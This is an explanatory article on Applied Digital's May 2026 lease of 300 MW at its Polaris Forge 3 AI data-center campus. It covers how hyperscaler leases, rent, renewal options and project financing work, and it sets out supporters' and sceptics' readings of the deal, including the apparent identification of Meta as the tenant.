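# Applied Digital's Polaris Forge 3 lease and its passing 1 GW of contracted capacity (May 2026)

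## Applied Digital and how data-center leases work

On 20 May 2026 Applied Digital (2026), a data-center developer in Dallas, announced that it had leased out 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Polaris Forge 3, its fourth AI campus. The lease covers about 15 years and $7.5 billion in rent. The company did not name the tenant, which had leased another of its campuses a month earlier. The deal raised Applied Digital's *contracted capacity*, meaning all capacity under signed leases, built or not, from 900 to 1,200 megawatts.

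The tenant is a *hyperscaler*, a company that runs cloud and AI computing at very large scale and often leases data centers from others. Microsoft, for example, owns many data centers and rents more. Applied Digital found its tenant about fifteen months before it expected to begin operations at Polaris Forge 3 in August 2027.

### From bitcoin to AI campuses

Applied Digital's business began in 2021, the year it gives for its founding, but the corporation dates from 2001, according to Applied Blockchain's *Form 10-K* (2022), the annual report it filed under an earlier name. In 2009 the corporation stopped filing regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to save money. In 2021 it became Applied Blockchain and went into cryptocurrency mining. Miners run specialized computers day and night to earn newly issued coins, so whether they make a profit depends largely on the price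 of electricity. In July 2021, while China was closing down its mines, the company put its first machines into an American firm's building.

Management soon concluded that housing other people's machines would bring steadier income than running its own. The company started building at Jamestown, North Dakota, in September 2021 and opened a 100-megawatt site there in February 2022. By 9 March it had stopped mining and sold its mining machines. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq in April. Customers at Jamestown owned their computers and paid Applied Blockchain a monthly fee for the building, electricity and upkeep. The company offered contracts of three to five years.

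The company took its present name in November 2022, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *Applied Digital Corporation*, an investor-data page. A month later it announced a small building beside the Jamestown site for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2023) gives the building's planned size as 5 megawatts at first and 9 later. In May 2023 the company also launched a cloud service that rented out access to GPUs. This was a different business, because a cloud company has to pay for the computers as well as the space to house them. Applied Digital soon ordered more than 26,000 GPUs.

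On 5 May 2026, Applied Digital transferred its cloud business to a separately listed company, ChronoScale, but kept about 97% of the shares, according to Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026), which covers the year to 31 May 2026. ChronoScale has its own managers, but Applied Digital's accounts still include its results.

Applied Digital's core business is leasing AI campuses. Its first AI building, with about 100 megawatts of capacity, opened in Ellendale, North Dakota, in October 2025 for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. At the end of May 2026, Applied Digital's crypto business still had 286 megawatts of hosting capacity at Jamestown and Ellendale, more than the AI business had in operation. All of it served one customer, whose contract had about a year and a half left.

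The bitcoin years gave the company practice in finding power and building quickly in North Dakota, but they are weaker evidence that it can build AI campuses. Its first sites were air-cooled, as Minot Daily News' *Data center developer invests east, looks west* (2026) noted, while the new ones need liquid cooling and much more elaborate backup. The Jamestown site took about five months to build, whereas Applied Digital allows 12 to 18 months for an AI building of 100 to 150 megawatts.

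### What the tenant rents

Applied Digital provides the building, the power supply and the cooling, and the tenant normally brings the chips. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains a detailed example, the contract CoreWeave signed in August 2025 for another building at Ellendale. Under it, the computers and cables that CoreWeave installs remain CoreWeave's property. Polaris Forge 3 has a different tenant and its terms may differ, but the CoreWeave contract is a good guide to how these leases work.

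The split matters because chips go out of date much faster than buildings. A landlord that owns no chips does not lose money when a better one comes out, but the next generation may need more cooling than its halls can supply.

Applied Digital also buys and installs equipment for tenants, a service known as fit-out, and charges them its costs plus a markup. In the year to May 2026, its AI hosting business took in $385.3 million, of which $270.6 million came from services and $114.7 million from rent and related charges. Fit-out income drops off once a hall is full, so that year's revenue is a poor measure of future lease income.

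Developers and tenants measure what they trade in megawatts, since power is scarcer than floor space. Two figures are in use, and they differ by a wide margin:

- *Critical IT load*, or net capacity, is the power available to the tenant's computing equipment. Each of the six halls in the CoreWeave contract has 25 megawatts of it, metered at the units that distribute power to the computers.
- *Utility power*, or gross capacity, is the power that the whole site may draw from the grid. Polaris Forge 3 is to have about 430 megawatts, for a critical IT load of 300.

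Most of the difference goes to cooling. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it also need electricity. Some power is also lost as heat in transformers and backup batteries, and offices and lighting use a little. The rest is reserve, because a site needs a grid connection large enough for the hottest afternoon of the year with every computer busy, even if it seldom draws that much. The 430 megawatts are therefore a maximum, and the site will not use 130 megawatts on overheads around the clock.

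The proportion is similar at Polaris Forge 2, the company's campus at Harwood, near Fargo. Minot Daily News reported that the campus needs about 280 megawatts of power, while Applied Digital lists its IT load as 200 megawatts. A developer that quotes utility power will therefore look about 40% bigger than one that quotes IT load for the same buildings.

### From land to rent

Broadly, a developer secures land and power, signs a tenant, borrows against the lease, builds the data halls, hands them over and collects rent. In practice these steps overlap, as at Harwood.

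Applied Digital regards power as the main constraint on new capacity. Cass County Electric, a local cooperative, sells the Harwood campus electricity that it buys from a larger cooperative, Minnkota Power. Applied Digital agreed to pay $75 million for a substation and a high-voltage line that Minnkota will own. The campus must also cut its consumption when the cooperative asks. Cass County Electric's chief executive, Paul Matthys, described it as "first off and last on" in a disruption, with diesel generators supplying power in the meantime. A campus can secure power before the lines to deliver it are built. In March 2026, when cranes were already lifting wall panels at Harwood, the substation and line still needed a state permit, and the hearing was a month away.

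A developer needs some money before it has a tenant. In September 2025, a Harwood subsidiary of Applied Digital borrowed $50 million from Macquarie Equipment Capital, partly to buy the land and transformers. The loan could run for two years, but it would have come due on 1 February 2026 if the company had not signed a 200-megawatt lease by the end of October. The company signed one that month. It had broken ground in August, before it had the loan or the lease. It also started work on the Delta Forge 1 campus before signing the lease there in April 2026. Starting early saves time, but the developer risks spending money on a site that no tenant leases.

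A signed lease makes much larger loans possible. Barraza reported in *Data Centers* that another subsidiary priced $2.15 billion of notes in March 2026 to help pay for Harwood. Such borrowing is *project debt*, secured on a particular campus and its lease, so lenders look closely at the tenant. They prefer one that is *investment grade*, meaning its credit rating indicates a low risk of default. The lowest investment-grade rating on the usual scales is BBB− or Baa3.

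In March 2026, CoreWeave's rating rose from BB, which is below investment grade, to A3, which is well within it, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* (2026). However, Applied Digital attributed the better ratings to CoreWeave's refinanced debt for two Ellendale buildings rather than to CoreWeave as a whole. Applied Digital judged the change, together with extra guarantees, to be good for the investors who had lent against those buildings.

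Todd Gale, Applied Digital's chief development officer, told Barraza that crews complete the building's shell before installing the power and cooling equipment. Between 1,500 and 1,800 people work on a North Dakota campus at the peak of construction. Once it is running, perhaps 80 to 120 people work there, more than half of them employed by the tenant. Applied Digital owes interest on its debt long before it collects rent, so it holds cash in reserve to pay lenders during construction.

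The landlord hands over a data center one hall at a time. Under the CoreWeave contract, an outside firm tests the power and cooling systems, and the tenant may enter early to prepare its space. The lease term and rent for each hall begin when the landlord has met a list of conditions. Applied Digital likewise records no rental revenue until a property is ready and the tenant has taken possession.

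A data-center lease can precede the first rent by more than a year because the developer needs the tenant's signature to borrow and cannot finish the building without borrowing. The tenant signs early to secure power that may be gone if it waits for a finished building.

### What the tenant owes

These are *take-or-pay* leases, under which the tenant owes rent for the capacity delivered to it, whether or not it uses that capacity. In the CoreWeave contract the monthly base rent for a hall is

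rent = rate per kilowatt × kilowatts contracted

and the rate rises every year. Applied Digital removed the actual rate from the published copy. At an invented rate of $100 per kilowatt per month, a 25-megawatt hall would cost 25,000 × $100, or $2.5 million a month, and CoreWeave would owe the same sum if half the computers stood idle.

CoreWeave also pays for all the electricity the building uses, including for cooling and common areas, and it may take over the utility contract if the utility agrees. The landlord therefore bears little of the risk that power prices will rise. It also loses no revenue if demand for AI computing falls, as long as the tenant can still pay.

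The *base term* is the initial lease period, about 15 years at Polaris Forge 3. If the term there starts separately for each hall, as it does in the CoreWeave contract, a hall that opens in August 2027 would be under lease until 2042. A *renewal option* is the tenant's right to extend the lease after the base term. CoreWeave has three five-year options and must renew for all its halls or none. It has no obligation to renew, so rent from the option years is not guaranteed.

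Applied Digital describes its leases as non-cancellable, and CoreWeave can choose to leave early only if it pays all the remaining base rent. But if a hall isn't ready by its target date, CoreWeave earns credits against its future rent after a grace period. Applied Digital also removed the credit amounts from the published copy of the lease. If the delay runs past a final date, CoreWeave may end the lease without owing the remaining rent, and Applied Digital warns investors that other tenants may have a similar right. Until the halls are ready, the rent therefore depends as much on the developer's builders, suppliers and utility as on the tenant's creditworthiness.

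## The terms of the Polaris Forge 3 lease

Applied Digital gave the main terms of the lease in its May release. In late July Applied Digital added the number of buildings, the delivery dates and the length of the renewal options in its annual report. Together the two documents give these terms:

| Term | Disclosed figure |
|---|---|
| Critical IT load | 300 MW, in two buildings |
| Utility power | about 430 MW |
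| Site | more than 600 acres in "a northern state" |
| Base term | about 15 years, take-or-pay |
| Rent over the base term | about $7.5 billion |
| Renewal options | three, of five years each |
| Rent if the tenant uses every option | about $18.2 billion |
| First operations | August 2027 |
| Delivery of the whole campus | second half of 2027 to second half of 2028 |

The site covers nearly a square mile, but the company did not say which state it is in, as Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus* noted.

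The August 2027 target covers only the first part of the campus. The rest could be delivered as late as December 2028. If rent starts hall by hall, as it does in the CoreWeave contract, the tenant might not owe the full amount until 2029.

Polaris Forge 3 probably has two leases, although people usually speak of one. Applied Digital counts two in its description of the campus but refers to a single lease in the notes to its accounts. Separate leases might later let the tenant keep one building and give up the other.

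### The rent

Spread evenly over the base term, the rent works out as follows:

- $7.5 billion ÷ 15 years = $500 million a year
- $500 million ÷ 300 MW = $1.67 million per megawatt a year
- $1.67 million ÷ 1,000 kW ÷ 12 months = $139 per kilowatt a month

These averages come from rounded figures, and the rent in any one year may differ. Dividing by the 430 megawatts of utility power instead would give about $97 a month and make the lease look 30% cheaper than it is.

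The Polaris Forge 3 rent is in line with Applied Digital's other hyperscaler leases, based on the same calculation using the company's totals. The average is also $139 at Polaris Forge 2, which has a different tenant, and about $138 at Delta Forge 2, a southern campus that the company leased out in June 2026. CoreWeave pays about $153 at Ellendale, or 10% more.

A landlord would expect more rent from CoreWeave, which was a riskier tenant when it signed. But Applied Digital gained less than the rent gap suggests, because along with the leases it gave CoreWeave warrants to buy about 21 million of its shares at a fixed price. The May release mentions no warrants for the hyperscaler.

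The $7.5 billion appears to be rent alone, without electricity. AI tenants generally reimburse Applied Digital for most of its property costs, including power. The company's accounts list minimum payments of $35.8 billion due under its AI leases, excluding those reimbursements. That is close to the $36.2 billion it reports as contracted revenue, so the headline figures can include little payment for electricity.

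Applied Digital generally passes the cost of power on to its tenants, but it has not described the arrangement at Polaris Forge 3. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 300 megawatts of computers all year would cost about $131 million before cooling, more than a quarter of the average annual rent.

Applied Digital, as landlord, still bears some costs. In the year to May 2026, it earned $99.8 million in base rent from its first AI building and bore about $9.4 million in operating costs, property tax and insurance. Those figures exclude interest and the cost of the building.

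### The renewal options

The tenant would have to renew three times to raise the lease's total from $7.5 billion to the maximum of $18.2 billion, so $10.7 billion, or 59% of the maximum, depends on renewals. If the first halls open on schedule, the tenant would make its first renewal decision by about 2042, and the last option would run until 2057 or 2058.

Three five-year options add up to 15 years, the same length as the base term. The option years must therefore carry a higher rent, about $713 million a year on average against $500 million. Applied Digital has not said how the rent gets from one level to the other. It could stay flat for 15 years and then jump by 43%, or it could rise steadily from the start. A steady rise of 2.4% a year would produce both of the company's totals:

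| Annual rent | Flat, with a jump at renewal | Rising 2.4% every year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $500 million | $421 million |
| Year 15 | $500 million | $587 million |
| Year 16, if renewed | $713 million | $601 million |
| Year 30, if renewed | $713 million | $838 million |

The table assumes the whole campus opens at once, which it will not do. The rent path matters because, on the rising path, the tenant would pay $79 million less in the first full year, when the project debt is likely to be near its largest. Applied Digital's reported revenue would not show the difference, because the company records minimum rent in equal amounts over the lease term, whatever the tenant pays in a given year.

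The payment schedule gives some indication of how fast the rent rises. Minimum payments across all the company's AI leases rise from $2,281 million in the year to May 2030 to $2,300 million the year after, an increase of $19 million, or 0.8%. Every building now under contract should be open by then, so the increase has to come from higher rents. If rent rose by 2.4% a year at both Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 1, where the same tenant has an equally large lease, those two campuses alone would add about $21 million, more than the entire increase. CoreWeave's rent also rises every year.

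The rent at Polaris Forge 3 therefore probably rises by less than 2.4% a year during the base term and steps up at renewal. In that case, the first full year's rent would be closer to $500 million than to $421 million. This inference from company-wide figures could be wrong because the schedule excludes what the company calls variable rent increases, which could include increases tied to inflation.

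It is also unclear how firmly the lease sets the rent for the option years. Applied Digital must have assumed some rent for the years after 2042 to arrive at $18.2 billion. If the lease resets the rent to market rates at each renewal, the $10.7 billion is only a forecast based on expected data-center rents in the 2040s and 2050s.

If the lease fixes the rent in advance, the options mainly benefit the tenant. If similar space costs more than the fixed rent in 2042, the tenant will renew and the landlord will miss out on the higher market price. If similar space costs less, the tenant can leave or threaten to leave to get a lower rent. Renewal is quite possible, because moving thousands of computers is expensive and large grid connections may still be scarce. But the landlord can't count on it, and if the rent is fixed, $18.2 billion is close to the most it could collect.

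Even if renewal were certain, the option years would be worth less than the base term because their rent arrives later. They would bring in 43% more rent, but discounted to the start of the lease at 7%, the rate at which an Applied Digital subsidiary borrowed in June 2026, they would be worth about $2.4 billion, compared with about $4.6 billion for the base term. These values assume flat rent within each period.

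Applied Digital excludes the option years from contracted revenue in its annual report. The $7.5 billion is the better figure for comparing this lease with others or with the cost of the campus.

### What take-or-pay covers

Take-or-pay protects the landlord if the tenant's computers stand idle, and the charge for leaving early protects it if the tenant ends the lease. Assuming flat rent, a tenant that left Polaris Forge 3 after five years, through no fault of the landlord, would owe about $5 billion, so it would have almost no financial reason to leave.

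The non-cancellable lease protects Applied Digital less in practice than its terms suggest. In its annual report, the company warns that if a customer uses its equipment less, it may have to lower its prices in some instances or risk losing the customer. One explanation is that a landlord with only three AI customers may prefer a concession to a lawsuit, especially if it hopes to sign the same customer again.

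The most immediate gap concerns late delivery. If the campus has two 150-megawatt buildings, each month of delay to one of them would defer about $21 million in rent. If the 15-year term starts at delivery, as in the CoreWeave contract, Applied Digital would collect that rent at the end of the term, but it would owe interest in the meantime.

A long delay could cost Applied Digital much more. The company warns that a customer may be able to claim damages or penalties as well as end the lease. The schedule has little slack, since the company signed the lease only 15 months before August 2027 and can take 18 months to finish a building of roughly 150 megawatts.

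Applied Digital must also keep the halls running to the service standards in its customer agreements, and it may owe credits against the rent if it misses them. In certain cases of repeated failure, a customer may terminate. A tenant with spare capacity would have a reason to enforce the standards strictly, since it would not owe the exit payment if it terminated because of Applied Digital's failures.

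Take-or-pay also protects Applied Digital only if the tenant can pay. If the tenant became insolvent, Applied Digital would have to pursue its claim alongside other creditors and find someone else to take 300 megawatts. The company calls this tenant "high investment-grade" and the one at Polaris Forge 2 "investment-grade", but it gives no rating and does not define "high". A default looks unlikely for now, but the tenant's rating could change over the 15-year lease.

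The safety of the rent also depends on which company signed, because large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries, which may own little. In March 2026, for example, CoreWeave moved its leases for one Ellendale building and half the halls in another to a subsidiary. In return, it gave the landlord guarantees that take effect if specified events occur, and agreed to provide a $50 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. If the hyperscaler leasing Polaris Forge 3 signed through a subsidiary without a similar guarantee, its own credit rating would be a poor guide to whether the rent is safe.

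Applied Digital has also guaranteed its own subsidiaries' obligations to CoreWeave, so the parent company could be liable if a subsidiary fails to meet them. Its descriptions of the Polaris Forge 3 lease don't mention a similar guarantee, but one may exist.

### Terms still undisclosed

Applied Digital left the following out of both its release and the description of the lease in its annual report:

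- **The tenant:** its name, its credit rating, the legal entity that signed, and any guarantee or deposit behind that entity.
- **The rent:** the amount in the first year, the size and type of any annual increases, and how the lease sets the rent for the option years.
- **Late delivery:** the target date for each hall, any grace period, the credits or damages for delay, and the date after which the tenant may leave.
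- **Service failures:** the standards the landlord must meet, the credits it owes for missing them, and how many failures allow the tenant to terminate.
- **Electricity:** whether the tenant pays for all of it, and who pays if the campus reserves grid power that it does not use.
- **The two buildings:** whether the tenant may renew or end the lease on one without the other, and whether a default on one counts as a default on both.
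- **Transfers:** whether the tenant may sublet the space or pass the lease to another company, and whether it would remain liable if it did.

The lease may differ from the CoreWeave contract on these points. A hyperscaler with a strong credit rating and many landlords to choose from could have bargained for easier exits or larger delay credits, but Applied Digital also had leverage because grid power is scarce and it had some to offer. The average rent does not show who got the better terms, because a tenant can accept an ordinary rent in exchange for strong rights if the building is late.

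## How supporters and sceptics read the deal

Both sides broadly accept the figures in the May release. They disagree about what a signed lease is worth before the landlord has built the campus or borrowed the money to build it.

The supporters include Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chairman and chief executive, and stock analysts at brokerages such as B. Riley, Roth Capital, Compass Point and Lucid Capital. The sceptics are a looser group of credit analysts, financial writers and critics of the AI boom, and some are only cautious. JPMorgan's credit analysts, for example, turned neutral rather than negative on Applied Digital's project bonds in October 2026.

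Both sides now know more about the tenant than Applied Digital disclosed in May. *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Faces $10 Billion Financing Test* (Scott, 2026), an article in Foreign Policy Journal, reports that JPMorgan's analysts identified it as Meta. On 7 December Applied Digital named a Meta subsidiary as the tenant of Delta Forge 1, in a filing described in *Applied Digital proposes $1.49 billion of notes. The cash has not arrived* (TKN, 2026), from the newsletter Second Order. The same customer leased Polaris Forge 3, so the tenant there is evidently Meta or one of its subsidiaries.

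### The supporters' case

Cummins's main evidence in May was that the customer had signed a second lease within about a month of the first. Cummins said in Applied Digital's release that the second lease "reflects the confidence we've built through disciplined execution". The argument depends on a hyperscaler examining a landlord's designs, finances and building record before it signs, which would make a second lease an informed judgment. In June the customer leased a third campus, Delta Forge 2. On Applied Digital's earnings call in July, Cummins valued the three leases, for campuses in three states, at about $20 billion.

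Supporters also value the customer's credit. After the May lease, US investment-grade hyperscalers accounted for about 65% of Applied Digital's $31 billion in contracted revenue, compared with about 54% without it. Each such lease makes the company less dependent on CoreWeave.

Supporters also believe that the company can build the same campus repeatedly. Cummins described Polaris Forge 3 as an extension of "a disciplined, repeatable AI Factory model", using the company's name for its campuses. In July Cummins explained this "franchise model", in which Applied Digital fills the same 15 to 20 leadership positions at each new site and each of those managers reports directly to headquarters. The company also reuses its suppliers and its building designs, which it adapts to the local climate. Cummins added that every major hyperscaler had already approved Applied Digital as a supplier.

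Most of the evidence that Applied Digital can deliver repeatedly comes from Ellendale. According to Cummins, the company delivered its first 100 megawatts there on time and on budget. In April, MarketBeat reported that Cummins had described that building as one of the world's few operating data centers of its size that carry liquid coolant directly to the chips. To supporters, this shows that a company that once hosted air-cooled bitcoin machines can handle liquid cooling, which is harder. Another 75 megawatts followed on schedule, and Compass Point repeated its buy recommendation, as AllMind's *Compass Point reiterates Applied Digital stock rating on data center milestone* reported. Scott wrote that 250 of CoreWeave's 400 megawatts were live by 1 October.

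The buildings then earn predictable income from the long leases. In the spring, Roth's analysts estimated potential net operating income (rent less running costs) at about $1 billion a year over five years, according to Investing.com's *Roth/MKM reiterates Applied Blockchain stock rating on lease growth*. At the time, the company had leased 600 megawatts and Roth expected a third hyperscaler lease. By 20 May the company had signed two more leases and doubled its contracted capacity.

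*Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Signs Its Biggest Lease Ever* (Scott, 2026) quotes Cummins explaining the profit on CNBC in November. He said tenants pay a yield in the low double digits on what the company spends, the company borrows at around 7%, and "we take the spread in between in locked in contracts". For example, a $1 billion campus built entirely with borrowed money and yielding 11% would bring in $110 million a year, leaving $40 million after $70 million in interest. The finance chief, Saidal Mohmand, said in October that a one-percentage-point rise in borrowing costs would not really change the economics of the company's leases.

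Some lenders appeared to agree. In June, investors sought five times as many bonds as an Applied Digital subsidiary was offering for a CoreWeave building at Ellendale, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave's borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*. CoreWeave is a weaker tenant than Meta, so supporters can expect investors to be at least as willing to finance Polaris Forge 3.

Finally, supporters expect more leases. In May, Cummins said the company was "actively marketing more than 1.7 GW of grid-connected utility power" at new and existing sites. That gross capacity would support about 1.2 GW of critical IT load if the ratio between the two were the same as at the four campuses then under lease, enough to double the contracted total.

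Supporters expect this capacity to earn higher rents. In July, Cummins said rates had risen over the previous six months and two existing customers were in advanced talks to lease a combined 250 megawatts more. In November, an investment-grade hyperscaler leased 150 megawatts at Polaris Forge 1, the Ellendale campus, for 18 years. The rent averages about $2.0 million per megawatt a year, 20% more than at Polaris Forge 3. Roth saw this as support for its long-held view that the company's rents would rise.

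Supporters can even see growing limits on data centers as an advantage. Cummins argued that each new restriction elsewhere makes "what we already own harder to replicate" (quoted in Prior, 2026, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Stock Slides 4%*). On this view, the company's sites and grid connections are scarce assets, and Polaris Forge 3 is one of a series of deals that should become more profitable.

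### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that Polaris Forge 3 had not been built when the tenant signed. Applied Digital had finished one AI building and was committed to delivering twelve times that building's capacity. A tenant's credit rating does not guarantee that the halls will be built or connected to power, and take-or-pay covers only finished halls.

Fitch flagged this risk in November 2025 at Cipher Mining, another bitcoin miner turned data-center developer, when it rated $1.4 billion of the company's notes BB−, three steps below investment grade. Cipher already had tenants under contract but still had to build the data center. Fitch cited "elevated completion risk", mainly because of the tight schedule, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion secured notes at 'BB-'* (2025).

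Moody's considered similar risks at a subsidiary of TeraWulf, which also moved from bitcoin into AI. In *Case Study*, Moody's lists construction, tenant concentration and experience in the sector among its concerns, but says long leases add stability. Neither agency was judging Applied Digital, but the company's position is similar.

Applied Digital acknowledges much of this in its own release, which ends with a list of risks that includes failure to complete campuses as planned, trouble raising money for construction, interruptions in power supply and dependence on a few customers. The list shows that the company treats construction and financing as unfinished, but not that management expects trouble, since companies attach such lists to most announcements of this kind.

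Sceptics also object that most of the contracted revenue is years away. Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Carries $36 Billion In Contracted Rent*, argued that the company would collect almost none of the money before 2029. In the quarter to August 2026 it earned $65.8 million in base rent, or $263 million a year at that rate, which is less than 1% of the $36 billion total. The company's total revenue that quarter was $341.9 million, but more than half came from low-margin fit-out work, according to Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Has $36 Billion In Leases*.

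The company must pay for construction much sooner. At the end of August it had $6.4 billion of debt and $3.7 billion of cash, some of it restricted to particular uses. JPMorgan's credit analysts estimated in October that three campuses needed about $9.7 billion in financing, including about $7.8 billion of debt. The remaining $1.9 billion would have to come from the company's cash, new shares or other investors.

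Those three campuses are Delta Forge 1, Delta Forge 2 and Polaris Forge 3, which supporters also cite as proof that the customer is satisfied. They make up roughly 800 of the 1,410 megawatts the company had under lease by the summer. Cummins acknowledged on 2 November that about 800 megawatts still needed funding. Mohmand later said the company expected to finish financing Polaris Forge 3 in the first quarter of 2027. That would be only five to seven months before the first halls are due to open, so a weak bond market could delay the opening.

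JPMorgan's analysts had a narrower worry about bond supply. They expected the company to sell many more project bonds, so they lowered their recommendation on those bonds from Overweight to Neutral, as Moadel (2026) reported in *Applied Digital Sinks 4% as Rotation Out of Debt-Funded AI Builders Extends*. When investors expect a borrower to issue many new bonds, they tend to pay less for its existing ones. The borrower may then have to offer a higher interest rate on its next issue, which can make further growth more expensive even if every tenant pays on time.

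Shareholders have another reason for caution, because a lease can be good for the tenant and safe for the lenders yet leave little for them. Lenders are paid first, then holders of preferred shares, and ordinary shareholders divide whatever remains. In the August quarter, interest alone exceeded base rent. New shares also spread what remains among more owners. The average number of shares, including those the company might have to issue, rose 37% in the year to May 2026, so an investor who began with 1% and bought no more would have ended with roughly 0.73%.

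Finally, sceptics point to how few tenants Applied Digital has. In the summer, three customers accounted for all $36 billion of its contracted revenue, with about 56% coming from the Polaris Forge 3 tenant and another 30% from CoreWeave. The Next Web warned in June that if CoreWeave's finances worsened, the income behind the Ellendale bonds would suffer directly. By November CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt, according to Scott. Trouble at CoreWeave could also make lenders warier of Applied Digital's other campuses, though each has its own project debt.

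The two largest tenants are also connected. The Next Web reported that Meta has agreed to spend $35 billion on CoreWeave's cloud services. CoreWeave's ability to pay its rent therefore depends partly on Meta. If Meta cut back its AI plans, Applied Digital's two main sources of rent could both weaken, or at least stop growing.

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, put the argument most starkly, writing on X on 4 December that Applied Digital was "existentially tied to CoreWeave" and needed to raise $10 billion to build for it. Zitron warned that both companies would face collapse if it failed. Scott pointed out that this confused the CoreWeave loan that prompted the post, which was backed by chips at another landlord's campus in Georgia, with Applied Digital's need for roughly $10 billion, which comes mainly from the three campuses leased to Meta. JPMorgan's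 estimate therefore supports the sceptics' case better than Zitron's warning does.

### Where they part

Many analysts accept much of both cases. Scott reported that between the summer and the end of October, they raised their average revenue forecast for the year to May 2028 to $1.95 billion, more than three times the figure for the year to May 2026. Over the same period, they went from expecting a profit of 13 cents a share to expecting a loss of 78 cents. Higher financing costs would help explain why the sales forecast rose while the earnings forecast fell. B. Riley's Nick Giles cut his price target on 30 October but still recommended the shares.

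The remaining disagreement comes down to four questions:

- What does the repeat lease prove? Supporters read it as a verdict on Applied Digital's work. It could also mean that a customer in urgent need of power took what was available.
- How much of the gigawatt is real? Supporters count megawatts when a tenant signs for them, while sceptics wait until the halls are financed, built and running.
- Will the power arrive on time? Supporters treat the grid connection as the company's most valuable asset, but it earns no rent at Polaris Forge 3 until electricity reaches the halls.
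- Will the rent exceed the cost of financing? Cummins's spread depends on what each campus costs to build and on the interest rate for billions of dollars that the company has yet to borrow.

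## What a second lease from the same tenant shows

Applied Digital announced the Delta Forge 1 lease on 23 April 2026 and the Polaris Forge 3 lease, with the same tenant, 27 days later. Neither campus was due to open for at least another year, so the tenant signed the second lease before Applied Digital had delivered anything to it.

### The Delta Forge 1 lease

In the first deal, a new US hyperscaler agreed to lease 300 megawatts of critical IT load for about 15 years, for a total of $7.5 billion (Applied Digital, 2026). Applied Digital had been preparing the site, in Rapides Parish in central Louisiana, since January without a tenant. The campus is a $3.6 billion investment, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*.

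Polaris Forge 3 is close to a copy:

| | Delta Forge 1 | Polaris Forge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lease announced | 23 April 2026 | 20 May 2026 |
| Location | Boyce, Louisiana | North Dakota |
| Site | more than 500 acres | more than 600 acres |
| Critical IT load | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Utility power | 430 MW | about 430 MW |
| Number of leases | two | two |
| Base term | about 15 years | about 15 years |
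| Rent over the base term | about $7.5 billion | about $7.5 billion |
| Renewal options | three, of five years each | three, of five years each |
| First operations | mid-2027 | August 2027 |
| Delivery | first half of 2027 to first half of 2028 | second half of 2027 to second half of 2028 |

Applied Digital (2026) did not disclose that Polaris Forge 3 is in North Dakota until its July results. Apart from location, the main difference from the tenant's earlier lease is that delivery runs about half a year later. Applied Digital expects to hand over halls to the same customer in both states for several months around the end of 2027.

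Miami Herald's *Applied Digital adds $1B in market cap on announcement of lease* pointed out that the April lease turned Delta Forge 1 from a speculative site into one with its space leased in advance. The lease did not pay for the construction. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital's AI Infrastructure Financing Model* described it as a catalyst for up to $600 million in funding, but half of that was a loan for a CoreWeave building at Ellendale and the other half was a credit line for the whole company.

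### The tenant's identity

In April Applied Digital described the tenant as a new, US-based, "high investment-grade" company and its second investment-grade hyperscaler. The first had leased Polaris Forge 2, the campus at Harwood. Cass County Electric, the cooperative that supplies power there, identified that tenant as Oracle in its *May Editorial*. The new tenant therefore could not be Oracle or CoreWeave, since both were already customers. Several other companies fitted the description.

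Applied Digital (2026) reported the April lease to the Securities and Exchange Commission by attaching the press release, and its annual report in July still did not name the tenant. In mid-November, *Data centres demand power guarantees from Big Tech* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that listed Oracle and Meta among Applied Digital's tenants, but did not link Meta to a campus. Meta had no comment.

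The December filing established who the tenant was at Delta Forge 1. For Polaris Forge 3, the identification also depends on Applied Digital's statement in May that the tenant was the same. There is little reason to doubt that statement, since the company was describing its own contracts to its investors.

Meta's third lease, signed in June, covers all 210 megawatts of Delta Forge 2 and about $5.2 billion in rent.

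The 150-megawatt lease at Ellendale in November may or may not be a fourth. Faisal (2026), in *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW*, reported that Applied Digital described the customer only as a "tier-one" investment-grade hyperscaler. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder*, a Swedish business report, also reported that the company would not name it. The description could fit Meta, Oracle or a new customer.

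### Why Meta came back so soon

Cummins credited the second lease to the company's execution. In May, one AI building was running at Ellendale, and crews were working at Harwood and in Louisiana. But Meta could have inspected nearly all of this in April too. Very little could have happened on a building site in the 27 days between the leases to change a careful customer's mind, so the second lease isn't separate evidence of Applied Digital's execution.

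The second lease shows that Meta was confident enough in Applied Digital in April or May to rely on it for 600 megawatts rather than 300. That confidence carries some weight, because doubling an order with one builder doubles the harm to the customer if the builder runs late.

The strength of the second lease as evidence depends on what Meta risked by signing it. Since a tenant owes no rent before delivery and may be able to leave after a long delay, a company that needs computing power could sign several such leases and see which landlords deliver. The lease would be better evidence if Meta had also put money at risk before the halls opened. According to Stan, Applied Digital has asked tenants for billions of dollars in guarantees before signing leases, usually to cover the cost of grid connections. A tenant that gave such a guarantee could lose money if the campus failed, so it would have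 good reason to examine the builder closely. It is not known whether Meta gave one for Polaris Forge 3.

A shortage of power could also explain the quick return. Applied Digital cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that US data centers could be more than 45 gigawatts short of power by 2030. On 8 April, two weeks before the first lease, management told investors that demand from hyperscalers was accelerating, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Digital Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. A customer in a hurry might take any large site with a credible opening date in 2027. Applied Digital would still deserve credit for finding the land and power for two such sites, but Meta's choice would be weaker evidence of its skill as a builder.

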